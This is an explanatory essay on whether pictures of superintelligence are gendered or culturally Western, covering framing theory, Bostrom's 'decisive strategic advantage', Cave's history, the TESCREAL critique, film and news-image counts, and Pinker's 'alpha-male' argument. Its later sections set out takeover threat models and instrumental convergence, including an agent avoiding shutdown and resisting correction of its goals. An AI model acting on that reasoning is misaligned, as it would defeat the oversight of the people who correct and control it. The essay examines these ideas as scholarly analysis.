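# Gendered and cultural framings of superintelligence

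## What does it mean to call a picture of superintelligence gendered?

Superintelligence means an intellect, usually artificial, that is far more capable than any human. Nobody has built one yet, so writers have to imagine it, and they tend to reuse a few older images: a ruler who takes over the world, a rival in a race, the creation of a lone genius. Critics, many of them feminist scholars or people who study how societies shape technology, call these images masculine, Western or both. Some have proposed alternatives based on care, fallibility or patience. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing harm, often reply that their worry rests on an argument about goals and power, and that the soundness of this argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

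The two sides often misunderstand each other because they use "gendered" in at least four different senses. Critics also tend to show that a picture is gendered and then conclude that it has misled people, without acknowledging that this is a separate claim.

### The basic terms

The usual definition comes from a philosopher then at Oxford. Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, used the word for any intellect that far outdoes human thinking in "virtually all domains of interest". A chess program fails the test, because it is clever only at chess. Bostrom left open what such an intellect would be made of and whether it would be conscious, and he gave it no sex and no character. (Some US government texts now use "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general, which is a far wider sense.)

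Bostrom called the question of how people could govern what such a system does "the control problem". He included two kinds of methods, limiting what the system can do and shaping its goals. Most writers now separate the two. Alignment means making an AI's goals and conduct fit what people want or what is good for them, while control means keeping the ability to correct, restrain or switch off an AI whatever its goals. Someone who objects to restraining a machine may not object to trying to give it good goals.

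"Framing" also has a technical sense. The communication scholar Robert Entman (1993), in *Framing*, described it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A writer can use a frame to define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though a frame in a given text need not do all four. Entman's example was American news in the Cold War, where journalists treated a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral fault and US support for the other side as the remedy. Two frames on the same technology can lead to opposite advice. Describing superintelligence as a machine that escapes its makers suggests slowing down, while describing its development as a race against a hostile country suggests hurrying.

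An imaginary is larger than a frame, which a single newspaper article can carry. It is a shared picture of the future a technology will bring, which a group or institution holds and uses to guide action, and it shows up in budgets, hiring and mission statements. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) quote one such statement, DeepMind's long-term aim to "solve intelligence", and count human-level AI among the dominant ways people now imagine what AI could become.

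### Four things "gendered" can mean

The easiest meaning to check is that a writer or designer has given the machine a sex through a name, a voice or a pronoun. Siri, Alexa and Cortana all launched with female voices in most markets.

A writer may also call the machine "it" and still give it traits that a culture associates with men or with women. Such traits are masculine-coded or feminine-coded, whether or not men or women have them more often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* calls the general practice "gender symbolism", the metaphorical use of gendered ideas for animals and inanimate objects. In this symbolism, analytic and quantitative thinking is labeled masculine, and intuitive and holistic thinking is labeled feminine.

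Researchers can measure this kind of coding. In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) used twelve language models, which represent each word as a long list of numbers. They subtracted "woman" from "man", "she" from "he", and so on for five pairs, then averaged the results into a single direction running from female to male. They scored about 100,000 English words and phrases by how closely each one aligned with that direction. Abstract terms tended to score as more masculine. On a scale from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), the most feminine tenth of the terms averaged 3.42 and the most masculine tenth 2.83. The correlation is small, about 0.17, so abstractness accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in gender score and is a poor guide to how any single phrase will score.

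Guilbeault and Desikan connect the tilt to AI through other people's experiments, in which participants saw ChatGPT as male by default but as female when its emotional support was emphasized. In another, giving a chatbot a nursing role only weakened the male default to roughly neutral. Guilbeault and Desikan infer that AI seems male when people present it as reasoning and female when they present it as care, though they note that their own evidence is correlational. *A Cracked Mirror* (2026) uses a more direct design. Participants chat with five AI partners for three minutes each and are not allowed to ask about gender, then rate how masculine or feminine each partner sounded and explain why. Nobody can chat with a superintelligence, so researchers would have to show people descriptions of one instead.

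"Gendered" can also mean that most of the people describing superintelligence are men. *Rebuilding Trust* (Ashwin, Agnew and colleagues, 2021), a statement by organisers of the group Queer in AI, argues that the field systematically excludes women, Black people and queer people, but it offers no counts of its own. The share of men may differ depending on whether one counts laboratory staff, people who write popular books, screenwriters or chief executives.

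Finally, a picture may favour some people over others. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that "intelligence" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and praises, so anyone who defines human-level AI has already decided which abilities are worth having. OpenAI's charter, for instance, refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". That phrase leaves out unpaid work in the home, most of which is done by women. The definition could therefore slight women's work without mentioning a male machine or a masculine trait. By contrast, an older test proposed by Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, uses a household task, requiring a machine to walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee.

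A picture of superintelligence can easily be feminine in one of these four senses (the machine's sex, its coded traits, the speakers, the beneficiaries) and masculine in another. For example, an all-male team could design an obliging assistant with a woman's name, and a critic would call it feminine in its sex and traits but male-dominated in its speakers.

### Presence, influence and error

Suppose a critic has settled on one meaning. There are still three separate claims to make with it, and they need different evidence.

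The claim of presence is that the framing exists in what people write. To support it, a researcher should list the marks of the frame before reading, have at least two people apply them separately and agree, and sample texts without picking the ones that fit. Comparing the sample with writing on other subjects also helps, since war metaphors turn up in writing about cancer and football too. A handful of quotations is not enough, because most authors mix their imagery. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay with the same title as the later book, opens with humanity's "dominant position" on Earth and a few lines later describes every human idea as passing through "the birth canal of the human intellect", so a critic looking for images of dominance or of birth would find either on the first page.

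The claim of influence is that the framing changes what people think or do. Entman warned that a frame in a text may not affect its audience, because its salience depends partly on what readers already believe. Testing the claim requires an experiment that randomly assigns people to different versions. Entman cites the best-known example, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose a programme against a disease expected to kill 600. When one option was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 per cent chose it, compared with 22 per cent when the same option was described as meaning that 400 would die. Nobody can run that experiment on governments, so a researcher needs records showing that officials relied on the frame and reasons to think they would otherwise have acted differently.

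To call a framing mistaken is to claim that it makes people believe something false, and showing that it influences them does not establish this. In the disease experiment, a change of wording moved the result by fifty points, yet both wordings were true. To show error, a critic needs some independent knowledge of the facts. No superintelligence exists to inspect, so the critic has to find either a step in the reasoning that fails or a possibility that the evidence supports equally well and the picture leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of the second from the study of human origins. Researchers who told the passage from ape to human as a heroic drama centred it on male hunting, and so overlooked accounts based on gathering food while minding children, or on language, which fitted the data equally well.

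### Origins and natures

Two mistakes are common enough here to have names.

The genetic fallacy is treating the origin of an idea as proof that it is true or false. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring shape of benzene came to him in a reverie about a snake biting its own tail, but the reverie is not evidence for or against the ring. Likewise, even if the psychologist Steven Pinker is right to call the fear of a power-hungry AI an "alpha-male" projection, the fear might be sound. Origins do matter in a weaker way. If someone believes a claim only because a group of experts agrees on it, and then learns that the whole group shares a blind spot, they have lost their reason to believe it. The claim may still be true, so it makes sense to look at the arguments.

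Essentialism is the view that members of a group share a fixed nature. It enters this debate when people explain the traits of an imagined machine by the supposed nature of whoever imagined it, claiming that men pictured a ruler because men want to rule and that women would have pictured a carer. Care ethics, the family of moral theories that starts from dependence and the meeting of needs, shows that this inference is unnecessary, because these theories count as symbolically feminine even when men hold them. The philosopher Susan Haack charged feminist theorists of knowledge with praising stereotypes of women as intuitive and emotional that they ought to reject. Their defenders answer that the view she attacked was held only briefly in the 1980s and was disputed. People make the same inference about cultures, as when a writer claims that "the Asian mind" sees machines as friends.

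### A worked case: "decisive strategic advantage"

Bostrom used this phrase for a lead, in technology and other respects, that is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", where "it" is a project to build machine intelligence or the machine itself.

The charge that Bostrom's picture of superintelligence is gendered fails if it is about the machine's sex. He calls the machine "it", and in the same chapter he uses "her" for an ordinary, cautious human who will not stake everything on a double-or-nothing bet.

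Critics have a case that Bostrom's picture of superintelligence has traits coded as masculine. "Strategy" and "domination" are words from war, and his table of comparable races consists of atomic and hydrogen bombs, rockets and missiles. Some early feminist theorists described a masculine style of thought in these terms, as oriented toward control. But the coding is more in the words than in the idea. Bostrom asks whether a project with a decisive lead would set up a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, and he allows that a singleton could be a tyranny, a democracy, an AI or just a strong set of global norms.

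Most of the speakers are men, at least around this book. Of the sixty people Bostrom thanks for long discussions, most have men's names. Katja Grace, one of the women he thanks, led the online reading group that discussed the chapter. In *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), she asked the group why anyone should expect an abrupt explosion in intelligence when invested money only grows steadily, a question that is hard to classify as a man's or a woman's.

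The picture does favour some people, and Bostrom raises the matter himself. He asks how many people's desires would control the winning project, and notes that the American electorate, about a tenth of the world's adults, ultimately controlled the atomic bomb. But this divides people by country rather than by gender. In 1945 it favoured a woman in Ohio who could vote over a man in Lagos.

So the claim that gendered language is present holds for one phrase, in the sense of coded traits, and extending it to the whole book would require counting such phrases. The evidence that this wording influences readers is anecdotal. The first example offered in Grace's group was the conquest of the Aztecs and Incas by Cortés and Pizarro. Another reader concluded that the theory assumes egoistic AIs, and a third answered that a singleton could devote itself entirely to others. The martial wording may have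 put conquest in their minds, but the definition mentions world domination, so a reader who understood it would also think of conquest. A proper test would give half the readers "decisive strategic advantage" and the other half something like "unmatchable lead", with the same definition. It would then ask both groups how likely they think a takeover is and what governments should do.

The claim of error depends on Bostrom's reasoning. In one of his scenarios, a project takes nine months to go from human level to the "crossover", when the system starts to do most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month head start therefore finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Calling the result an unmatchable lead doesn't change that gap. The doubtful part is the speed. Bostrom grants that in a slow transition several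 projects would probably advance side by side. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, writing in Grace's group, agreed that very fast jumps could give one project such a lead but thought them unlikely.

The wording could mislead in one place, by suggesting that whoever gains the advantage will use it to rule. Bostrom doesn't claim this. He points out that the United States may have held a decisive military advantage for some years from 1945 and did not take over the world, and he lists what restrains human organisations, including aversion to risk, moral rules, and conspirators' fear of one another. He does go on to argue that these restraints might not bind an AI. If that argument is wrong, the critics are right that there is an error here, but to show it they would have to examine how AI systems come by their motives, since the phrase's military tone is at most a hint about where to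 look.

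## Where did the picture of a ruling, masculine superintelligence come from?

Bostrom wrote about strategy and domination in 2014, but the idea that the cleverer party ends up in charge is nearly as old as Western philosophy. The idea of a lone man making the creature in secret is about two hundred years old. These ideas have separate histories, so when critics trace the whole picture to a single source, the dates often don't fit.

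### Intelligence as a licence to rule

In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), the Cambridge philosopher Stephen Cave examined how people have used the idea of intelligence and found that they repeatedly used it to justify rank. Plato proposed that philosophers, who learn quickly and remember well, should be kings, a radical suggestion when the alternatives were democracy, monarchy and inherited aristocracy. His pupil Aristotle used the same idea to defend the existing social order. He wrote that some people are born to rule and that reason is what marks them out. He thought that men who work with their minds have more of it than men who work with their hands, that men in general have more than women, and that humans have more than animals. He also thought that everyone lower down is better off under a master, so the ruler in his scheme is both clever and male.

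In Cave's account, this view lost influence in Christian Europe, which prized piety above cleverness and where kings claimed their thrones from God or from their fathers. It came back from the seventeenth century onwards because it was useful to republicans and colonial powers. Republicans who wanted to end hereditary rule needed another way to pick rulers, and Thomas Jefferson proposed a "natural aristocracy" of virtue and talents. Colonial powers justified taking other people's land by claiming that those people lacked intellect. The Victorian cleric Frederic Farrar justified even the extermination of the Tasmanians on the ground that such peoples had added nothing to the world's knowledge, arts or morals.

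By then Europeans were also trying to measure intelligence by measuring skulls, but they had to give that up by the middle of the nineteenth century because the evidence didn't support it. Francis Galton then argued in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that people inherit mental ability and that it determines their success in life. He coined the word "eugenics" for the project of helping the "more suitable races or strains" to outbreed the rest. Cave notes that even Galton thought people also needed zeal and hard work to succeed.

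The modern intelligence test began in 1905, when the French psychologist Alfred Binet designed a set of short exercises to find children who needed special schooling. He did not mean it for fine rankings, but American psychologists who belonged to the eugenics movement turned it into a ranking. Lewis Terman published the Stanford-Binet version in 1916 and predicted that it would reveal large racial differences. The US Army tested 1.75 million recruits in the First World War, and Carl Brigham used the results in a 1923 book, where he placed the "Nordic race group" at one extreme and Black Americans at the other. Brigham later admitted that his racial analysis was baseless, but by then the book had helped to bring in much stricter immigration laws. Cave takes no side on whether general intelligence is scientifically sound, and he says that these abuses don't discredit testing as a whole.

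Cave suggests that someone raised in a culture where superior intellect entitles its owner to be master will expect a superior machine to be master too. H. G. Wells had already made this connection with aliens in *The War of the Worlds* (1898), where he asked readers horrified by the Martians to remember what Europeans had done in Tasmania. Cave uses the same idea to explain the AI researcher Kate Crawford's 2016 remark that the loudest voices on the dangers of superintelligence were "affluent white men". On his account, people whose standing rests on a claim to be the cleverest have the most to lose when something cleverer arrives.

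Cave's history is well documented, but its link to the fear of machines is a conjecture. He presents it as one, writing that the history makes the fear "easier to understand". Crawford's remark is weak support for the link, because affluent white men were also the loudest in dismissing the danger as nonsense, and in most other debates about technology in 2016.

A rival explanation traces the picture to natural history. In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler predicted in a New Zealand newspaper that machines would one day stand to humans as humans stand to horses and dogs. The mathematician Alan Turing cited Butler in 1951, when he said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. The two lines of thought overlap, since Aristotle also ranked humans above animals, but Butler was predicting who would rule rather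 than arguing about who should. A person can agree with Butler without thinking that intelligence gives anyone a right to rule. Most AI safety researchers are in that position, since their argument for expecting a takeover is about the means that almost any goal would require.

### The eugenics argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the line from Galton further than Cave does. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they argued that eugenics is the source of the values that lead so many companies to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of what human minds can do. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, describes the framework behind this goal, in their words, as "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century".

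In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's argument. The first wave of eugenics, led by Galton's followers, tried to change who had children, which takes generations. A second wave came in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it possible in theory to change people within one generation. Transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to exceed present human limits, connects the two. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres group transhumanism with six other outlooks: Extropianism and Cosmism, which look forward to space settlement and new kinds of mind; singularitarianism, which expects superhuman intelligence fairly soon; Rationalism, a community devoted to better reasoning; effective altruism, which uses evidence to do as much good as possible;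 and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. The initials spell TESCREAL.

According to Gebru and Torres, the seven outlooks form a bundle partly because their members overlap. Billionaires among them have also put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle's causes. Followers of all seven expect either a paradise or an apocalypse, and the same people often predict both. Members share an "obsession with IQ", and some have supported the work of Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve* (1994), which suggested that racial gaps in test scores might be partly genetic. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views or realize how close they are to them, but argue that the bundle drives the race to build it.

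When Microsoft researchers described their tests of the language model GPT-4 in 2023, they took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 newspaper statement, as the blog post *The General Intelligence of Robots* (2024) noted. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson had drafted the statement to defend *The Bell Curve*, which Charles Murray co-wrote. The definition covers reasoning, planning and learning from experience and doesn't mention race. The researchers did draw on the literature around the book, but quoting the definition doesn't commit them to Murray's opinions.

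The best-known reply is Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan grants that the label describes something real. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, and Marc Andreessen, an investor who thinks delay costs lives, disagree about nearly everything, yet both assume that human minds aren't special and that AI will largely decide the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. But people can share assumptions without sharing a creed. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI and reject transhumanism, and many people who build AI have never heard of any of the seven outlooks. Gebru and Torres concede the last point, so Brennan's objection is stronger against Torres's other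 writing, which treats the bundle as one dangerous religion, than against the narrower claim about the AI race.

The dates are a bigger problem. *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry by Torres, says the movement began in the early 1990s, with earlier roots in eugenics and nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism, and became enormously influential in Silicon Valley from about 2015. Computer scientists had already proposed machines with general abilities at Dartmouth College in 1955, so the movement can't explain why they wanted to build them. It may still explain why so much money went into the effort sixty years later, which is closer to the question Gebru and Torres set out to answer.

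"Eugenics" literally means good birth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014), most parents have eugenic aims in this literal sense, but the word's history includes forced sterilisation and the Nazi death camps. Modern transhumanists say that they differ from Galton because they want people to choose enhancement freely. Gebru and Torres doubt that this separates them from him, because they find the old contempt for supposedly inferior people still common among transhumanists. Measuring how common it is would require a survey of AGI researchers and a comparison group, such as physicists or lawyers, rather than quotations from a few prominent figures.

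Even if the argument succeeds, it is more about race, class and disability than about gender, since sexism is one of several attitudes the paper lists. It also does little to explain the idea of a superintelligence that rules, because Galton wanted better people and had no notion of a machine that would govern them.

### From Frankenstein to the singleton

The ruling, masculine superintelligence has a literary ancestor in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, which criticises the man who makes the creature. Galluzzo's *The Singularity in the 1790s* begins with Shelley's father, the radical philosopher William Godwin. In 1793 Godwin asked readers whether they would save Archbishop Fénelon or his chambermaid from a burning palace if they could save only one. Godwin chose the archbishop because his books would improve thousands of readers, and said he would choose the same way if the maid were his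 own mother. The same treatise ends by predicting that reason will make humans sexless, sleepless and almost immortal. Godwin softened these views after marrying the feminist Mary Wollstonecraft, who died a few days after their daughter's birth.

That daughter published *Frankenstein* in 1818. Victor Frankenstein works alone to bring dead matter to life. He dreams that "a new species would bless me as its creator and source" and thinks no father could deserve more gratitude. Galluzzo reads this as a fantasy of male birth, in which the wish to master nature turns into a wish for power over other beings. Victor then abandons what he has made. When present-day critics object to the lone genius who makes a mind and neglects his duties to it, they are repeating an objection that a woman made before computers existed.

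Frankenstein's creature is only partly a model for superintelligence. He is male, very strong and quick to learn, but no cleverer than an educated man. He does claim power over his maker, telling Victor, "You are my creator, but I am your master; obey!" He wants a female companion, but Victor tears up her half-finished body for fear that the pair will breed "a race of devils". This is an early form of the worry about a machine that can copy itself. A century later, the Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in his play *R.U.R.*, taking it from a Czech word for forced labour. His robots kill their makers, but they are a workforce in revolt and win by numbers.

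The idea that a machine could rule through superior intellect entered the technical literature in 1965, in a short argument by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention humans would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He added that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, and that it is sometimes worth taking science fiction seriously.

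Good compares his machine with "any man", which was ordinary usage in 1965, but he doesn't describe it as a ruler. He only implies that it might become one if it isn't "docile". That word comes from the Latin for teachable, and people have applied it to pupils, livestock and, in older books, wives. Good was an enthusiast at the time, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He later changed his mind. James Barrat reported in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that Good wrote in 1998 that "survival" should probably read "extinction", and that international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover. He blamed a race between countries rather than the machine's character.

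Later writers no longer assumed that the machine would be docile. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, wrote in 1993 that Good's machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Bostrom added a political element in a 2006 paper on the singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. He was thinking partly of world government. A singleton could stop arms races and other unwanted contests that nobody can leave. He proposed that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one, which could turn out well or badly.

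*Superintelligence* combined Good's intelligence explosion with the singleton. If the explosion is fast enough, it gives one project a decisive lead, which the project can use to build a singleton. In this argument, superior intellect brings power because it brings better technology sooner, and the argument doesn't require that it also bring a right to rule. That makes it very different from Aristotle's and Galton's views. It more closely resembles the story of Victor Frankenstein, since both involve a maker who gets one chance and can't undo the result. Neither the explosion nor the singleton is male or female, so the case for calling the combination masculine has to rest on the preference for a single winner.

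### Machines that command and machines that oblige

Engineers and companies were giving women's names to machines that took orders while writers imagined machines in command. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum named his conversation program ELIZA after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in *Pygmalion* whom a professor teaches to talk like a lady. Voice assistants continued the habit. UNESCO's 2019 report on them, *I'd Blush If I Could*, takes its title from the reply Apple's Siri used to give when a user called it a sexual insult. In 2020 the communication scholar Daniel Sutko studied products such as Alexa and found a marked association between femininity and AI. This fits the pattern Guilbeault and Desikan inferred, that people hear AI as male when it reasons and female when it cares for them.

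Two films illustrate the division between a male machine that gives orders and a female one that serves a man. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, on which Good advised the director, the computer HAL has a man's voice and kills most of a spaceship's crew. In *Metropolis* (1927), an inventor builds a robot that looks like a woman, and the city's master uses it to mislead his workers.

Films that break the rule are just as easy to find. HAL, a ship's assistant, and Tony Stark's computer in *Iron Man*, a butler, both have men's voices. In *I, Robot* (2004), the central computer has a woman's face and voice, and it tries to seize power to protect people from themselves. The assistant in *Her* (2013), which also has a woman's voice, outgrows human company and leaves. Anyone can list films that support either view, so the counts matter more than the examples.

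### Counting makers, faces and machines

In a 2023 article, Cave, Kanta Dihal, Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney examined 142 influential films featuring AI, released between 1920 and 2020, and found 116 characters who worked as AI scientists, engineers or company heads. Nine of them (the reported 8 per cent) were women, eight scientists and one chief executive. The first did not appear until 1997, as a comic villain in *Austin Powers*. Because the study chose influential films, the figure describes what large audiences saw, which makes it relevant to claims about the public imagination. Men also outnumber women in real laboratories, but by less. Cave's 2020 paper put women at about one in five of the technical staff at Google and Microsoft.

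This count supports the idea that films show AI as the creation of men. It covers AI of every kind and counts only the people, so it can't be used to tell whether the machines are male. The four researchers also didn't test audiences. *The gendered lens of AI* (Chen, Zhai and Sun, 2024) cites them for the view that military and corporate imagery makes AI seem more masculine, but the film count can't show that influence.

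Chen and colleagues did their own count using AITopics, a collection of AI news that the main American AI society maintains. They took articles from 2010 to 2022 on 325 websites, and software found 28,199 images with exactly one face. People often quote that number, but the gender count uses only the 21,595 images in which the software judged the face to be human, which excluded robots and cartoons. Of the human faces, 83.5 per cent were men's, with little change over the years and no significant difference between newspapers, technology sites and social media. The software mistook men for women more often than the reverse, so the true share of men is probably a bit higher.

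The main result is solid, but it is again about people. One group of images consists largely of close-ups of well-known AI figures, so the study partly measures who is famous in the field. In the mainstream news, women were 14 per cent of the faces in that group and about 26 per cent in the group showing people giving talks. (Cave and Dihal have argued separately that such images are also overwhelmingly white.)

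A second finding, that the images show women as disempowered, is much weaker. The software couldn't judge posture or gesture reliably, so two assistants coded 2,000 images by hand, and only 439 of those had every feature clear enough to use. Women were more likely to look away from the camera and to stand in the background, but the odds shifted by about 3 per cent or less. Women were also slightly more likely to stand upright, which the researchers had listed as a sign of authority. Their model predicted a person's gender correctly 68 per cent of the time. If the 439 images had the same mix of men and women as the rest, always answering "man" would have been right about 83 per cent of the time.

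The only count that covers superintelligent machines themselves comes from Sci-fi interfaces, a blog about technology in science fiction. Its *Gendered AI* sorted AI characters in films and television into narrow, general and super, the last meaning beyond humans in reasoning, prediction and learning. Characters of roughly human intelligence were the most likely to have a gender. Superintelligent characters had one less often, and those that did were more often female or another gender other than male than in the other two categories. This is the opposite of what the picture of a masculine ruler suggests, but *Gendered AI* warns that the numbers are small enough for the differences to be noise. It also compares gender only with level of intelligence, so it doesn't show whether superintelligences that rule are more often male than those that don't.

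## Is the fear of a power-seeking superintelligence a projection of male psychology?

In 2015 the website Edge asked scientists and writers about machines that think. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker answered that stories about AI taking over "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He found it telling that so few of the people who tell these stories imagine an AI that develops "along female lines". Writers still repeat this criticism. It can't be dismissed as a genetic fallacy, because most of Pinker's argument is about where an intelligent system's motives come from, and it would be just as strong if everyone who predicted an AI takeover were a woman.

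### Pinker's argument, premise by premise

Pinker gives the fullest version of the argument in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, which leaves the goal itself open, so a very intelligent system could want anything. Pinker argues that humans combine intelligence with a desire to beat rivals and amass resources because natural selection, a competitive process, produced their brains. Engineers make AI, so it need not have the same desire. Pinker concludes that anyone who expects an intelligent machine to enslave its makers has mistaken a circuit in one primate's brain for the nature of intelligence. He ties the argument to male psychology by further claiming that despots and psychopathic killers owe their appetites to "testosterone-sensitive circuits".

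In *We’re told to fear robots*, a 2018 extract in Popular Science from one of his books, Pinker compared the fear to a worry that jets will start carrying off cattle now that they fly better than eagles. He added that a designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that cheerfully barbecue themselves for people to eat.

Michael Shermer, founder of the magazine *Skeptic*, repeated the argument in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017) and went further in a second article that year. He listed acquisitiveness, competitiveness, vengeance and bellicosity as traits that the "mostly male writers" of such stories had projected onto AI, and that no programmer would bother to build in.

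The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, focus more on the survival instinct in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They argue that intelligence is an adaptation, like horns or claws, and doesn't by itself make an animal want to rule. They consider the survival instinct a separate adaptation, which AI systems lack because they didn't evolve. Zador and LeCun conclude that robots will stay under human command even in the worst case, and that weapons and job losses deserve more worry.

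Most AI safety researchers accept nearly all of these premises. In September 2014 the American blog Hot Air, under the title *You should be terrified of superintellligent machines*, reposted a passage in which Bostrom warned that an AI's motives could be far less humanlike than a scaly alien's, because the alien would have evolved and so might care about food, injury or offspring. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also separates goals from intelligence. The two sides disagree only about Pinker's last step, the inference that anyone who expects a takeover must be assuming a wish to dominate. This inference holds only if nothing else could lead a machine to take power.

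### "Along female lines"

Pinker's alternative was an AI that can solve problems but has "no desire to annihilate innocents or dominate the civilization". Read literally, this is essentialist, because it credits women with a shared nature that lacks the wish to dominate and uses that nature as a model for machines. It also contradicts Pinker's second premise. Natural selection shaped women's brains too, so an AI with no evolutionary past has no more reason to resemble a woman than a man, and expecting it to be gentle because women are gentle is also projection.

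A more charitable reading is that Pinker only needed an example of high intelligence without a drive to conquer, such as the world's roughly four billion women. But hardly any men try to dominate civilization either, so men would also serve as an example, and the word "female" adds only an average difference between the sexes. Shermer's paraphrase overstated Pinker's point by calling the female outcome "equally possible". Pinker had complained that people overlook this outcome, which does not imply that it is as likely as the alternative.

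Zador and LeCun come closest to offering evidence about sex and dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance, but males sometimes fight over females. From these and other observations, Zador and LeCun infer that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. But two species are a small sample, and spotted hyenas, whose females outrank the males, could be used to support the opposite conclusion.

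Their thought experiment is more useful than their inference. If people had descended from elephants, they suggest, they might associate intelligence with cooperation and see no link to dominance. That is a good reason to distrust the link, but it makes the projection a product of primate psychology, which women would share. The sex of the writers also doesn't separate those who fear a power-seeking superintelligence from those who doubt the danger, since Pinker, Shermer, Zador and LeCun, who doubt it, are men too.

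### Power as a means

Émile Torres, who later traced the race for AGI to eugenics, defended the worry about takeover in a 2017 reply to Shermer, *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*. Torres gave the example of people who build a suburb and destroy ant colonies because the ants are in the way, without hating ants or wanting to rule them. Torres added that no serious expert was afraid of an alpha-male AI, only of a powerful one with the wrong goals.

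Safety researchers call the general form of this reply instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources, becoming more capable and keeping their goals unchanged. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, credit it to Bostrom and to earlier work by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the example of a robot told to fetch coffee to show why an agent would try to stay in operation. Even if the robot doesn't value its own survival, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

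A toy case based on a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021 shows the reasoning more exactly. A robot at a fork can turn left into room A, where it stays, or turn right into a hall and choose room B, C or D. Nobody knows what the robot wants, so each room gets a random value drawn from the same distribution. Each room then has a one in four chance of being the most valuable. Turning left is best only if that room is A, so turning right is best for three goals in four.

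The result comes from symmetry. If a goal makes A the best room, swapping A's value with B's gives a goal for which the robot should turn right. Swapping with C or D gives two more. With n rooms on the right, the share of goals that favour turning right is n/(n + 1), which is 99 per cent for ninety-nine rooms. If room A stands for being switched off, and the other rooms stand for whatever the robot could do if it kept running, then most of the random goals give it a reason to avoid being switched off, even though none of them includes survival, power or rule.

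The result weakens quickly if the robot is penalised for turning right. Suppose the values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the penalty is c. The share of goals for which turning right is still best is then 3/4 − c + c⁴/4, so a penalty of 0.25 cuts it to about half. Even with ninety-nine rooms, the same penalty lowers the share from 99 per cent to about 74. An engineer could build in such a penalty by giving the robot a goal that scores disobedience much lower than obedience.

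The toy case also involves no conquest, because the robot has the hall to itself and takes nothing from anyone. A takeover requires that people or their property stand between the machine and what it wants, and that the machine can get past them easily. Pinker disputes the second condition. He argues that without human cooperation an AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat", because somebody has to build its processors, supply its power and connect it to the world. This is a serious objection to the takeover story, but it is about what an AI could do and would hold whatever the AI wanted, so it doesn't support the claim that the fear is a projection of male psychology.

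Pinker also discusses AI that causes a disaster without wanting power. In his example, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town because its orders didn't mention the residents. He calls such scenarios "self-refuting" because they assume that humans are clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and that the AI is brilliant at physics but very bad at understanding instructions. He says that interpreting what people mean is part of intelligence.

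The second half of this sits badly with his first premise. An intelligent system may well understand that its makers don't want the town flooded. Whether it cares is a matter of its goals, and Pinker has already argued that goals don't come with intelligence. The first half is stronger, because engineers do test things. A safety researcher has to explain why the tests would miss the problem, or why nobody could fix it afterwards. Instrumental convergence is supposed to answer the second question, since a system that gains from keeping its present goal also gains from resisting correction. (Whether people should want to control such a system at all is another dispute.)

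### Do trained systems have random goals?

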